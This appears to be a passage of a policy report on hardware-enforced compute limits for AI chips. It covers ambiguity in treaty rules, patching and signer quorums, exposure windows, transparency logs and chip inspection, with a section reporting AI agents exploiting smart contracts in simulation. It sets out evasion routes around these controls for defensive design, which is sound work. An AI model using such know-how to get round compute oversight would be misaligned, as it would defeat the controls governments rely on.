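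These totals depend heavily on a few thefts. Fortune (2025) put the loss at the exchange Bybit in February 2025 at $1.4 billion, about two-thirds of Hacken's figure for access control that year. Exchanges keep far more money behind one signing system than most contracts ever hold, so the dollar figures partly reflect where money is held.

Even so, the comparison is relevant to choosing between a clever rule and a simple licence. Every rule format, including the fixed counter, depends on signatures. A designer who moves a judgement from the chip to a licensing office avoids one kind of failure but becomes more exposed to the kind that has cost cryptocurrency owners most. A licensing office that signed whatever its software presented could repeat Binance's mistake even if it never lost its key.

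### What AI agents can do with a flawed contract

In late 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, tested AI agents on 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. The agents worked on copies of the blockchains, so no real money was at risk. Ten models, with up to eight attempts each, together produced working exploits for 207 of the contracts. Some of the models might have read about the older attacks in training, so the team separately examined the contracts exploited after the models' training data ended. The agents exploited 56% of these, up from 2% a year earlier.

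The newest large test, *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), gives a lower figure. It drew on 541 real incidents across nine blockchains, and the best agent setup exploited 43.7% of its cases, detected the flaw in 37.5% and repaired it in 23.4%. The lower exploitation score doesn't mean that agents got worse, because it is for one setup, while the 207 successes pooled ten models. The agent that took the most simulated money ran on GPT-5.5 and cost $2.39 a case.

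Scores also depend on how testers choose their cases. On EVMbench, a benchmark from OpenAI and two partners, agents exploited 72.2% of a selected group of flaws. Peng, Wu and Zhou objected in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (March 2026) that the benchmark used audit reports published before any of the models came out. They concluded that agents reliably catch well-known patterns but can't replace human judgement. Stronger models have come out since, so it is safer for a rule writer to assume that an attacker's agent will find any flaw of a familiar kind.

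Signers can run the same agents before they sign. When an agent attacks a contract, an increase in the agent's balance shows that the attack worked. But an agent testing a chip rule would have to find a workload that the rule allows and the agreement forbids, and it can't recognise one if the agreement is unclear.

### Encoding one sentence of a treaty

Suppose that governments agree on "no training run above 10^26 operations". Programmers who turn this sentence into a rule have to settle several questions that the negotiators may never have discussed. (A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a partly trained model.)

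| Term | What the sentence leaves open |
|---|---|
| Training | When a model writes practice answers and then learns from them, does the writing count? |
| Run | Do abandoned attempts count? If a developer merges two models, do their totals add up? |
| Operation | Is a multiplication with its addition one operation or two? Does 8-bit arithmetic count as much as 16-bit? |
| Restart from a checkpoint | Does the total carry over, even if another company made the checkpoint? |
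| Imported data | If another model wrote the data, do the operations that trained that model count? |
| Above | When the total reaches the limit, may the developer keep and use the model as it stands? |

Two careful programmers could agree on all but one of these questions and still write rules that give different results. Both rules below carry totals over from a checkpoint and differ only in how they treat imported data.

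```
Narrow rule:
  total = operations in this session
        + history of the checkpoint
  allow if total < 10^26

Wide rule:
  total = operations in this session
        + history of the checkpoint
        + history of every model that wrote the imported data
  allow if total < 10^26
```

Now take a developer who trains a new model, saves it, and later resumes training on practice problems written by an older model.

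| Stage | Operations | Narrow rule | Wide rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the older model | 2 × 10^25 | Not counted | Counted |
| Train the new model | 7 × 10^25 | Counted | Counted |
| Have the older model write the problems | 0.5 × 10^25 | Not counted | Counted |
| Resume training the new model on them | 2 × 10^25 | Counted | Counted |
| Total | | 9 × 10^25, allowed | 11.5 × 10^25, refused |

Engineers could prove that the evaluator is correct for both rules and that each rule matches its author's specification, and still not know which rule the governments meant.

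Neither rule is obviously right. Under the narrow rule, a developer could spend 9 × 10^25 operations on a teacher model and the same again on a student that learns from the teacher's output, so the student would benefit from nearly twice the permitted computation. The wide rule closes that gap but can block harmless work, because ordinary web pages now include text written by many models. A small model trained on text from a dozen models that each took 10^25 operations would start with a total of 1.2 × 10^26, and the chips would block its training from the start. A compromise might count only data that the developer generated on purpose, but a chip can't detect why data was generated.

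Smaller choices, such as how to round, can matter as much. With 64-bit integers like Cedar's, the signers would have to count operations in larger units, say 10^18. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second takes about 17 minutes to complete one unit. If the chip rounds each session's count down, as Balancer's contract rounded its amounts, every 15-minute session counts as zero, and a run of any size passes if it is split into such sessions. If it rounds up, a one-second job uses as much of the allowance as a 17-minute one. Trail of Bits warns that the usual advice, to round in the system's favour, no longer works in every case. Here the chip has to store the remainder and add it to the next session's count.

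Thresholds and renewal dates have also caused losses. White's *K3 Capital's yield-bearing sBOLD vault drained in flash loan attack* describes a vault that ignored deposits below a set amount when it calculated prices. Attackers used small deposits to take nearly all of its $3.43 million. SlowMist, a security firm that keeps a public list of such incidents, recorded one in October 2026 in which a lending contract treated a scheduled repayment as received when the date changed. That restored about $1 million of credit, which the attacker drew a second time. A programmer could make the same mistake with a usage cap that resets with each licence, because it needs the same bookkeeping.

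### Would chip rules fare better than contracts?

The record of smart contracts probably overstates the risk for chip rules in some respects. Developers deployed more than nine million contracts on one blockchain between April and October 2025, and nobody reviews most of them. Signers might approve a handful of chip rules a year, after experts from several governments had read each one. A stranger can also call a contract from anywhere and be paid within minutes, whereas only somebody with access to governed chips can test a rule on them.

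The record also lists only failures and doesn't count the contracts that worked. The closest figure to a base rate comes from Xiao and colleagues, who ran agents on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The agents could profitably exploit two of them, or about one in 1,400. This is a minimum, because the agents presumably missed some flaws and ignored others that paid too little.

The same study found no meaningful link between a contract's complexity and the amount an exploit yielded, which depended mainly on how much money the contract held. But every contract in that comparison had already failed, so the study can't show whether simpler rules make failure less likely.

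Other differences make chip rules more exposed. The chip's owner gains most from a rule's exact wording and also chooses the workloads the rule is applied to. He can spend months trying variations on his own hardware, most of them legal. Companies already design around the wording of export rules, as Nvidia did with the A800.

A successful evasion might also go unnoticed. A contract failure is visible because money disappears, and Cetus switched off its main pools within half an hour. If the narrow rule allows a run that the negotiators meant to ban, there is no such loss, and the chips sign a truthful attestation that the total was 9 × 10^25, so the parties to the agreement could use the rule for years without learning that it was wrong.

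The governments can at least decide in advance whether the text or the code prevails. If the code does, a developer who exploits a gap in it has complied, as some said The DAO's attacker had. If the text does, a developer may be in breach even though every chip allowed the work, so the governments need inspectors and a way to settle disputes. Letting the text prevail seems better for a treaty, because governments can negotiate a few sentences more easily than they can foresee every workload.

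### Limits, staged release and shadow running

Trail of Bits recommends *secondary controls* that limit the damage when the main code is wrong. Its examples are rate limits, delays before a change takes effect and the power to pause. The four-week lock on The DAO's money worked as such a delay.

For a chip, the most useful secondary control may be a simple licence counter running alongside the training rule. With weekly licences, the signers get at least one chance to look at a 100,000-chip cluster before a run passes 10^26, even if the training rule counts nothing. They can also compare the two counts. If the chips have used up a week's licence but the training rule has counted almost no training, either the owner used the chips for a lot of other work or the rule missed some training, and an auditor can ask which.

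In a staged release, the signers apply a new rule to a few clusters first, so that a mistake in the rule stops only those clusters. They would have to choose whole clusters, because a limit on training runs means little on a single chip. A staged release suits a new exemption or a higher limit. It works less well for a stricter rule, because owners can move their work to clusters that haven't received it yet, and rival governments would argue about whose clusters go first.

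*Shadow running* avoids that argument. Each chip evaluates the new rule on real work but enforces only the old one, and reports where they disagree. If the narrow rule were in force and the wide rule ran in shadow, a report would bring the question of imported data back to the negotiators the first time a developer trained on another model's output, before any chip had refused a job. Shadow running roughly doubles the work of evaluating rules, and the reports have to leave out details that would reveal the owner's methods.

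If 3,000 independent jobs pass a trial without a false refusal, the true rate of false refusals is probably below one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. But this bound covers only the kind of work that owners did during the trial, and an owner who had found a gap would wait until the trial was over. Balancer's vulnerable pools handled ordinary trades for about four years before someone made the balances small enough for the rounding to matter.

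To find evasions, the signers need people who are trying to evade the rule. They could publish the rule early and pay for any workload that it allows but the agreement forbids. AI agents could do much of the searching. If the rules are in a small decision language, a solver can also compare two independently written versions and produce a workload on which they differ, but it can't find a gap that both versions share. Someone would still have to judge whether each submitted workload breaks the agreement, which is possible only if the negotiators defined their terms.

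## Patching a flawed rule system already in the field

Sooner or later somebody will find a workload that a rule wrongly allows, or a bug in the code that applies the rule. By then the chips are in their owners' data centres, and the signers have to repair them from a distance. The *patching paradox* is an argument that such repairs undermine themselves:

1. The more a rule system can express, the more bugs it contains.
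2. Bugs need patches.
3. Patches need an update path, meaning code on the chip that accepts new firmware and new rules.
4. The update path can replace any rule, so it belongs to the trusted computing base.
5. Every step towards safety by patching therefore enlarges what the signers must trust.

### How much of the argument holds

Bugs tend to increase with the amount of code, as they did in eBPF. Dalrymple denies that this is inevitable. He cites HACMS, a project that the US military research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that engineers can write software with no exploitable bugs, and he expects AI to make the necessary proofs easy to produce. The xv6 proof supports that expectation. But signers would still have to patch an evaluator that was proved to meet its specification if the specification did not match the treaty.

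Signers can work around some bugs until a firmware fix is ready. For example, if an evaluator mishandles lists of more than 1,000 keys, they can send shorter lists. This doesn't work when the attacker chooses the input, such as a malformed message sent from another chip.

A chip maker could also leave out the update path and replace faulty chips. At $30,000 each, replacing 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion. Even chips with an update path may need replacing. Ansari relays a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that owners have to replace hardware when a cryptographic method built into it becomes obsolete. If a fixed circuit checks the signatures on updates, the chip is no longer safe to use once its signature scheme is obsolete.

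The signers must trust the update path, because anyone who controls it can install a rule that always returns "allowed". The amount of code involved is fairly modest. Wilde, Briongos and colleagues (2026), in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments*, built an update system for *enclaves*, programs that a processor isolates from the rest of a computer, on chips for cars and connected devices. It added about 750 lines of code to the trusted computing base: 540 to handle updates and moves to another device, 160 to stop an attacker from restoring old saved data, and 50 to keep trusted time. *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (2018) describes an earlier design for Intel processors, which needed 217 lines for one component and 940 for another just to move enclaves between machines, not counting Intel's libraries.

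*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) applies the 750-line figure to governed AI chips, but it is probably too low for them. Wilde and colleagues' system relies on one vendor's key and updates only the enclaves, not the firmware that protects them. A chip with rival signers also needs code to count signatures, handle expiry and change the list of signers.

Even if the real figure were 2,000 lines, the signers would add them only once, because the tenth patch goes through the same code as the first. So patching enlarges the trusted computing base once, not with every patch as the paradox claims. Each patch may still be wrong, though, and after each one some chips keep running the old version for a while.

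### Rules as data and the number of firmware releases

Defenders of expressive formats respond to the paradox by arguing that signers should need fewer firmware updates when rules arrive as data for an unchanged evaluator than when rules are written into the firmware.

The 26 rule changes counted earlier allow a rough test. A chip could have followed 15 of them, and with the rules in firmware, all 15 would have needed a new release. A parameter file would have cut that to seven, and a small decision language to five, all five for new measurements. The reply is therefore right about moving rules into data, but most of the benefit comes from the simplest format. The decision language saves only two more releases, so if its larger evaluator needed three extra bug fixes over the same period, it would require more releases than the parameter file.

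### Who can approve a patch, and who can block one

Petrie and Aarne give a procedure for approving new firmware. The chip computes a hash of the firmware and goes through the attached signatures. It skips any from a signer who isn't on its list or whom it has already counted, and checks the rest against the signers' public keys. It accepts the firmware once it has counted *k* valid signatures from the *n* signers on the list. Without the check for repeats, one government could sign three times and be counted as three. The procedure covers only signatures, so other code has to check version numbers and expiry dates.

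The number of signatures required, *k*, determines who can block a patch. If each signer has one vote and any three of five can approve an update, no signer can block one alone. Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to resist this arrangement, because the other signers could pass a rule that throttles the type of chip or model one state mainly uses. Their basic design instead requires every member of a small group of major states or blocs to sign.

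Requiring unanimity protects each state from abusive rules, but it also lets any state veto repairs. A government that has found a way around the limit has an obvious reason to veto a fix. Aarne and Petrie describe how it could gain a further advantage by refusing to sign any updates for other countries' chips, which would then lock when their firmware expired.

Signers can require more signatures for some changes than for others. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for new firmware and a smaller majority for changing a parameter within a set range. With five signers, this might mean four signatures for firmware and three for moving the training cap between 10^25 and 10^26. Three signers could then lower the cap within days while all five discussed the proper fix. Without the range, three signers could set the cap to zero and halt everyone's chips.

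An update may also change the list of signers or the thresholds. Dalrymple wants this so that a scheme started by one or a few countries can become multilateral without new chips. The signers could also use it to remove a stolen key. But an attacker who gets a single malicious update accepted can make himself the only signer, leaving the legitimate signers with no way to send a repair.

### Making owners install the patch

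Owners will usually install a patch promptly if the flaw endangers them, for example by exposing their models. If the flaw lets them exceed a limit, they have a reason to wait. Aarne and Petrie therefore give each firmware version a limited life, for example three months, or one month for the first versions. A chip locks if it hasn't received a newer version by the end of that period.

Petrie and Aarne describe a similar scheme in which each licence specifies the lowest firmware version that may use it. Licences can arrive by any route, so an isolated data centre can receive them without risking a leak by using a *data diode*, a link that physically carries data in only one direction.

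The choice of clock matters more here than for the plain licence counter. If a chip measures a version's life in clock cycles, an owner can switch off chips with a known flaw and run the flawed version next year on the unused cycles. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports to reduce this hoarding. A real-time clock that keeps running while the chip is off would solve the problem more directly, but it adds a component the signers must trust.

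Rollback protection makes the chip refuse any version older than the minimum it has recorded. Without it, an owner could install the patch, send an attestation to prove it, and then go back to the flawed version. But rollback protection can also reward delay. A state that installs the patch a month after its rivals can exploit the flaw for that month, while the rivals can't go back to do the same. To withdraw a bad patch, the signers would also have to reissue the old code under a higher version number.

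### When the signers can't agree

Expiry also gives the signers a deadline. If they can't agree on a new version in time, every chip locks, including those doing lawful work. To avoid this, Aarne and Petrie would let some fraction of the signers extend the current version's life.

If one signature is enough for an extension, a government could publicly approve a stricter version and secretly extend the old one for its own data centres. The chips there couldn't tell that a newer version existed. Aarne and Petrie consider three remedies, each with limits:

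- **Require more signatures for an extension.** This makes secret extensions harder but gives more power to those who refuse to sign. With three signers and two signatures needed, any two can threaten to let the chips lock unless the third makes concessions.
- **Have chips attest to their version.** A government could claim that some of its chips were lost in transit when it had really moved them to a secret data centre.
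- **Keep each signer's private key in a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs.** The processor could then refuse to sign two conflicting approvals. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

The third remedy would also help with an evidence problem that Petrie and Aarne raise. A signature proves that a government signed an update, but proving that it signed no others probably requires evidence from every device that holds its signing key.

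Extending a version with a known flaw gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw. The baseline ruleset would avoid this by letting an expired chip fall back to restrictive rules instead of locking. Aarne and Petrie think it could make extensions unnecessary, and they compare it to a bill of rights because it would always allow sufficiently small computations. Gomes similarly proposes that a chip that misses a check-in should lose some capabilities but keep running.

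But the baseline is irrevocable, so like a boot ROM, it can't be patched by the signers without the users' cooperation, as Petrie and Aarne acknowledge. An owner can reach it just by letting his firmware expire. Choosing the restrictions is also hard. If the baseline only slowed chips to a tenth of their speed, 100,000 of them could still perform 10^26 operations in about 116 days. It would also have to limit the number of chips working together, and the code for that limit would have to be right the first time. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be very difficult to build into early versions.

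They also discuss a *ratchet*, under which rules can only become more permissive. Signers could achieve this by making updates voluntary, since owners would install only the updates that gave them more freedom. But then nobody could force owners to install a security patch.

### The exposure window

The *exposure window* runs from the day the signers learn of a flaw to the day the last chip stops using the flawed version. An owner can renew that version just before the patch appears, so the longest window is the time the signers take to agree on a patch plus the full life of a version. The table assumes that the signers take 14 days to agree on a patch, and that each chip needs its own licence and performs 10^15 operations a second.

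| | 90-day life | 30-day life |
|---|---|---|
| Time to agree on a patch | 14 days | 14 days |
| Longest remaining life | 90 days | 30 days |
| Exposure window | 104 days | 44 days |
| Operations that 100,000 chips can perform in the window | 9.0 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^26 |
| Licences those chips need each year | About 400,000 | About 1.2 million |

The shorter life cuts the window by 58%, but it still leaves time for more than three training runs of 10^26 operations. Preventing even one would mean closing the window within about 12 days, before the signers in this example have agreed on a patch, so they would need a second control that doesn't share the flaw, such as an independent licence counter with small allowances.

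A shorter life has drawbacks. Each chip needs about twelve renewals a year instead of four, and any failed delivery can stop lawful work. The signing offices also use their keys three times as often, which gives thieves more chances to steal them. In a dispute among the signers, chips start to lock within 30 days instead of 90, so a government that refuses to sign gains leverage sooner.

The signers could also stop renewing the flawed version as soon as they learn of the flaw. The window would then last at most 90 or 30 days, depending on the licence, because no owner could renew while the signers worked on the patch. But if renewals fall evenly through the period, about 16% of 90-day licences and 47% of 30-day licences would expire before the patch arrived on day 14. Every owner would also learn from the sudden refusal that there was a flaw to look for.

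Fourteen days may be optimistic. AMD took 83 days to give its customers the first fix for its microcode flaw, and it didn't have to negotiate with rival governments. At that pace, the windows would be 173 and 113 days, and the signers' delay would account for most of the shorter one.

### A delay that kept a bug open

Compound is a lending service on Ethereum whose users vote on changes to its code with a token called COMP. Under its rules, every change must wait at least seven days. According to the news site Blockworks, the delay was meant to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through.

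Proposal 62, a change to the Compound protocol, took effect on 29 September 2021 after voters approved it by 729,781 votes to none. It fixed an earlier bug and gave Compound more control over its rewards, but it also introduced a bug that let some users claim far more COMP than they had earned. Morris (2021) reported in *Compound protocol bug accidentally sends $90 million to users* that these users had received more than $90 million within two days.

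Within hours of the bug's discovery, a developer submitted a stopgap to turn off the rewards, but it had to go through the same review, vote and delay. Voters supported the stopgap, but its author cancelled it because it would have broken other services that collected the rewards automatically. A fuller repair took effect on 8 October, nine days after the bug. According to Compound (2021), users had returned about 163,000 COMP by the middle of the month, and about 200,000 were still missing. Tally, which publishes a newsletter on this kind of voting, estimated the loss at around $60 million.

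The delay did give users time to react to changes they disliked. A similar delay on a governed chip would protect owners from a rogue majority of signers, but a one-week delay would lengthen a 44-day exposure window to 51 days. Tally describes two ways to shorten such a delay. A small group could have emergency powers to bypass the vote, as one does at Compound's competitor Aave, or urgent changes could use a fast track that needs a higher share of the votes.

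The fast track would suit chips better because it doesn't give extra power to a small group. A patch signed by all five governments could take effect at once, while one signed by four could wait a week so that the fifth government and the owners could examine it. The extra signatures would protect against abuse more than against mistakes, since nobody voted against the flawed Proposal 62.

### Telling the signers about a flaw

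The signers must know what a patch fixes to approve it responsibly. In October 2026, two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites, showed how hard it is to keep such knowledge private.

*What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) gives the timeline for the worse of the two. Researchers' findings led to a private advisory on 27 August. PHP's developers finished the fix on 18 October and planned to release it on the 22nd. On the 20th, an anonymous post and screenshots of an attack tool spread online, and a security company publicly confirmed the flaws. PHP released the fix on the 21st, a day early.

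Attackers had started before the leak. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October and reports that mass activity began shortly after the patch came out. The early attackers may have heard about the flaw or found it themselves. Once a patch is out, anyone can compare it with the old code to find the flaw. A week after the release, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that the exploits had hit targets in four countries and that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls.

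PHP's deliberations had taken much longer than the private advisory period. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that a 2024 audit had already pointed to the flaw. The security team worked by consensus, couldn't choose between several imperfect fixes, and "feared the repercussions of shipping the wrong choice". Work stalled and restarted for months. The final fix touched 390 files. A month later, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported a new flaw that reopened the same attack path. For a governed chip, each such flaw would start a new exposure window.

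Unlike PHP's developers, the governments that sign chip rules might have a reason to leave a flaw unpatched, because they may also own thousands of the chips. A government that learns of a flaw on the first day can start a forbidden training run at once. If the flaw exposes data passing through the guarantee processor, the government may also be able to read its rivals' models. It can delay the patch by asking for more tests before it signs. A government that finds a flaw itself has even less reason to report it, because its rivals could then exploit the flaw until the patch arrived.

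The signers could hide the fix inside a routine release, but most of them would then be approving code without knowing its purpose, which is what a rogue signer would want. AI tools would also make the hidden change easier to find.

A better option is to agree on an emergency measure in advance. If a signer reported a serious flaw, a smaller majority could temporarily lower the training cap or the permitted cluster size before anyone circulated the details. This would help only if the flaw left those limits working. A government could also invent a flaw to slow its rivals, so the measure should expire after a week or two unless the signers have seen proof.

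A neutral technical body could instead receive reports, prepare the patch and give it to every signer at the same time. The signers would then have less time to exploit the flaw before the patch was ready, but they would have to trust the body's staff to keep the flaw secret. They would still need time to review the patch, unless they had agreed to let the body release urgent fixes without them. Such an agreement would give the body control of the update path, and therefore the power to replace any rule on every chip.

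## Making new rules readable to treaty partners and chip owners

A government may have two weeks to decide whether to sign an urgent patch, and a chip owner may have no vote at all. Both need to know what the new rule does. Publishing the rule helps, but an owner can understand every line of it without knowing whether his chips are running it.

| Question | Method | What the method can miss |
|---|---|---|
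| What does the rule say? | Published source and a plain-language statement | Consequences that nobody noticed in the wording |
| What will it do to my workload? | Dry run on the owner's own logs | Work the owner hasn't done yet |
| Is this the rule my chip runs? | Reproducible builds, a public log of signed versions, attestation | A chip with altered hardware |
| Can it do anything undeclared? | Analysis of the evaluator, inspection of sampled chips | Flaws too subtle or too rare for inspectors to find |

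### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay within US export limits for China, has no rule engine, but in 2025 it still faced the question about undeclared functions. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the chip, as Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*. In its notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for "tracking and location" features and said US experts had described Nvidia's location and "remote shutdown" technologies as mature. It also demanded proof materials, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

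Nvidia replied in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Within two weeks of the summons, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had been discouraging companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work.

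This is imperfect evidence about trust, because Beijing also had commercial reasons to favour Chinese chips. But Nvidia's firmware is closed, so a Chinese buyer who took the denial seriously had no good way to check it.

Chip owners also need to know who can change a mechanism, because an accurate description of it today doesn't tell them what its maker will require next year. When Nvidia introduced its later location software in December 2025, it again denied that there was a kill switch, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025). The service was largely optional until the November 2026 requirement for foreign neoclouds, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. The company's stated reason was possible smuggling, as quoted in Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU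 Smuggling* (2026).

### Comparing two versions of a rule

A small rule format makes it easy for each government to write its own viewer, but some parts of a rule are still hard to interpret. A list of approved devices is a list of public keys, which look like random numbers, so the signers must also publish who holds each key. Someone then has to check those names by ordinary investigation.

Even a rule that everyone can read may have consequences that nobody intended. Suppose the current rule allows training runs below 10^26 operations. The signers want to halve the limit but spare medical researchers, so they propose a lower threshold and one exception:

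```
Old version:
  allow if total < 10^26

New version:
  allow if total < 5 × 10^25
  allow if developer is on the medical list
```

*Change-impact analysis* compares the decisions of two versions instead of their wording. Kathi Fisler, Shriram Krishnamurthi and colleagues built an early tool for it, Margrave, which they applied to access-control policies in 2005. A signer could ask such a tool which workloads the change would stop:

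```
Query:
  find every case that the old version allows
  and the new version refuses

Result:
  total is at least 5 × 10^25 and below 10^26,
  and developer is not on the medical list
```

That is what the negotiators wanted. The opposite query, for cases that the old version refuses and the new one allows, gives a less welcome result:

```
Result:
  total is at least 10^26,
  and developer is on the medical list
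```

The exception has no limit of its own, so a listed developer could train a model of any size. The signers can fix this by adding "and total < 10^26" to the exception. The opposite query then returns no results.

These results are exact. The two thresholds divide all possible totals into three ranges, and a developer is either on the list or not, so the tool has only six cases to check. A rule with ten inputs and two thresholds for each would have 3^10, or about 59,000, cases, which a computer can still check easily. For larger rules, the signers can use a solver, as Amazon does for its access policies.

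| Format | Can a tool find every difference between two versions? |
|---|---|
| Fixed counter | Yes. The rule never changes, so only the allowances can differ |
| Signed file of parameters | Yes, by comparing the fields |
| Table of preset predicates | Yes, by checking each case |
| Restricted decision language | Yes, with a solver, though formulas that multiply measurements together may take too long |
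| General bytecode or new firmware | Not in general. Tests can find differences but can't show that none remain |

The comparison assumes that both versions receive the same measurements. If a new firmware release counted operations differently, the same rule would stop different runs, and the query would not reveal the change. The signers should therefore avoid changing the measuring code and the rule in the same release.

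### Dry runs

The query describes the affected workloads with totals and lists. To find out which of his own jobs are among them, an owner can do a dry run, in which a copy of the evaluator processes logs of past work on an ordinary computer. Nothing confidential has to leave his building, and unlike shadow running, a dry run sends the signers no reports.

Suppose a chip owner has 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, and the log records a run of 8 × 10^25 operations that took a little over nine days. Under the new threshold, the chips would have stopped that run on the sixth day. Knowing this, the owner can object before the rule takes effect or split the work differently.

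Testing a rule on past logs can also give false reassurance. If a chip owner's largest run last year took 3 × 10^25 operations, it would pass, but a run four times as large this year would not. The owner should scale the logs to match planned runs. A dry run would also miss a clause that stops every chip on a chosen date next year, because none of the logged jobs ran on that date. In a small decision language, the clock is an input like any other, so a query for every case the rule refuses would reveal the clause. And if a new rule uses a measurement that the old firmware didn't record, the owner can't test it on past logs.

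### Matching the published rule to the chip

An owner can use attestation to get hashes of the firmware and policy running on their chip. A plain rule record needs no further processing, so the owner can hash the published bytes and compare the result with the attested policy hash.

Firmware is harder to match because people read source code, but chips run the compiler's output. Compilers often insert details such as the build time, so two people who compile identical source may get different files. A *reproducible build* removes those differences, so anyone can compile the source and check that the hash matches. Developers of Debian, a version of Linux, have worked on this for more than a decade and can now reproduce most of its packages.

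Even then, the compiler may be malicious. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed in 1984 that a compiler could insert a backdoor into the programs it compiles, including later versions of itself, without leaving a trace in any source code. Rival governments would therefore have to agree on a compiler and examine it too. A proof about the compiled bytes, like the one for the xv6 kernel, would avoid the need to trust the compiler.

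A matching hash shows an owner that his chip runs the published version, but it doesn't show whether other chips run something else. Web browsers faced a similar problem in 2011, when an intruder at the Dutch company DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google's sites and others. The response was Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs where anyone can look for certificates that should not exist.

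Such a log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. To show that a rule is among a million entries, the sender needs only 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A governed chip could require this evidence before accepting any rule or extension. Secretly extending an old version would then be much harder, because chips would accept only extensions that others could see.

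The log's operator might show one version to the public and another to an isolated chip. To prevent this, observers from rival blocs can act as *witnesses*. Each signs the log's latest hash only after confirming that the log has kept all its earlier entries, and the chip requires several of their signatures. This adds the witnesses' keys and a short hashing loop to the trusted computing base. The evidence can still be a fixed-size record, because 32 hashes are enough for a log of four billion entries. But witnesses who refuse to sign can block a new rule, so the signers would need a quorum for witnesses as well.

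Apple combined these steps in Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in 2024. An iPhone is supposed to send data only to servers that attest to running software listed in a public log. But Apple designed the hardware at both ends, and rival governments would not want one company in that position.

### Looking for undeclared functions

Dalrymple wants owners to be able to trust that a flexHEG device will never expose their data, whatever firmware it receives later. A small decision language helps because it has no instruction for sending data, so if the evaluator is correct, a rule can only return a decision. A bytecode program that reads the accelerator's memory could leak information even through the timing of its decisions. New firmware can do whatever the hardware permits, so the hardware would have to limit what data can leave the device.

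Inspectors therefore have to examine the chips themselves. Aarne and Petrie suggest choosing about one finished device in a thousand for extensive testing, including detailed imaging to compare its circuits with the agreed design. If an attacker gets *n* altered chips past every earlier check, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.999^*n*.

| Altered chips | Chance that the sample includes one |
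|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.99% |

Sampling works well against someone who needs 10,000 chips for a forbidden training run, but does little against someone who wants to steal a model, since one altered chip may be enough for that. The table also assumes that inspectors recognise any altered chip they sample. If they save money by imaging only a tenth of the sample, the chance of imaging at least one of 1,000 altered chips falls to about 10%.

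Aarne and Petrie would add other safeguards, including assigning chips to testing facilities at random. Each customer would also receive a random selection of chips, so that an attacker couldn't arrange to buy the altered batch. Aarne and Petrie would publish the whole inspection procedure, because the most likely attackers are the participating states, which would know it anyway.

### Joint and duplicate designs

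Governments may still worry that a flaw is part of the agreed design. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. One remedy is to design the device jointly and make each side justify every choice, which would make it harder to slip in a weakness. Aarne and Petrie consider this especially useful for the secure enclosure, because physical defences are harder to verify by mathematical proof than code is.

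If the blocs can't cooperate that closely, each could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Neither bloc would have to understand the other's chip, and a third country could trust the pair if it believed the blocs would not collude. Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplication might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. Both sides would still have to trust the part that compares the outputs, which would need its own enclosure, perhaps one bloc's inside the other's.

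Using two independently written evaluators to guard against backdoors works better with simple rules. With a rich language, the two will probably give different results on some unusual inputs, as the 5G message parsers did, and each mismatch would lock a chip. Anyone who found such an input could use it to shut down a rival's data centre. If rules use only fixed records and a few comparisons, engineers have a realistic chance of eliminating every mismatch beforehand.

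Another option is for each bloc to build the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want its rival's enclosures to be hard to open. Aarne and Petrie reject this approach for the guarantee processor, because the bloc that built the processor could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use that flaw to restrict its rival.

### Trusted processors for nuclear inspections

Arms control researchers have worked on a similar problem since the late 1980s. Inspectors could confirm that an object is a real warhead by measuring its radiation, but a full measurement would reveal secrets about its design. An *information barrier* takes the measurement and shows only "pass" or "fail". The host country must be sure that the device doesn't leak those secrets, and the inspectors must be sure that the host hasn't hidden a switch that makes it show "pass".

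Kütt and Glaser (2019) report in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that almost thirty years of work had not produced a widely accepted system for such measurements. They trace the failure to a lack of trust in the electronics. Most prototypes used fairly complex computers, and one ran a version of Windows XP. A project that Britain and Norway began in 2007 came closer, using a simple 8-bit processor and publishing its software and circuit diagrams.

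Kütt and Glaser went further and built a barrier around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor, designed in the 1970s, has 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, reconstructed its whole circuit and rebuilt it from separate transistors. A processor this limited leaves little room for hidden functions. It is also implausible that its makers planted a flaw to defeat a nuclear inspection device designed forty years later.

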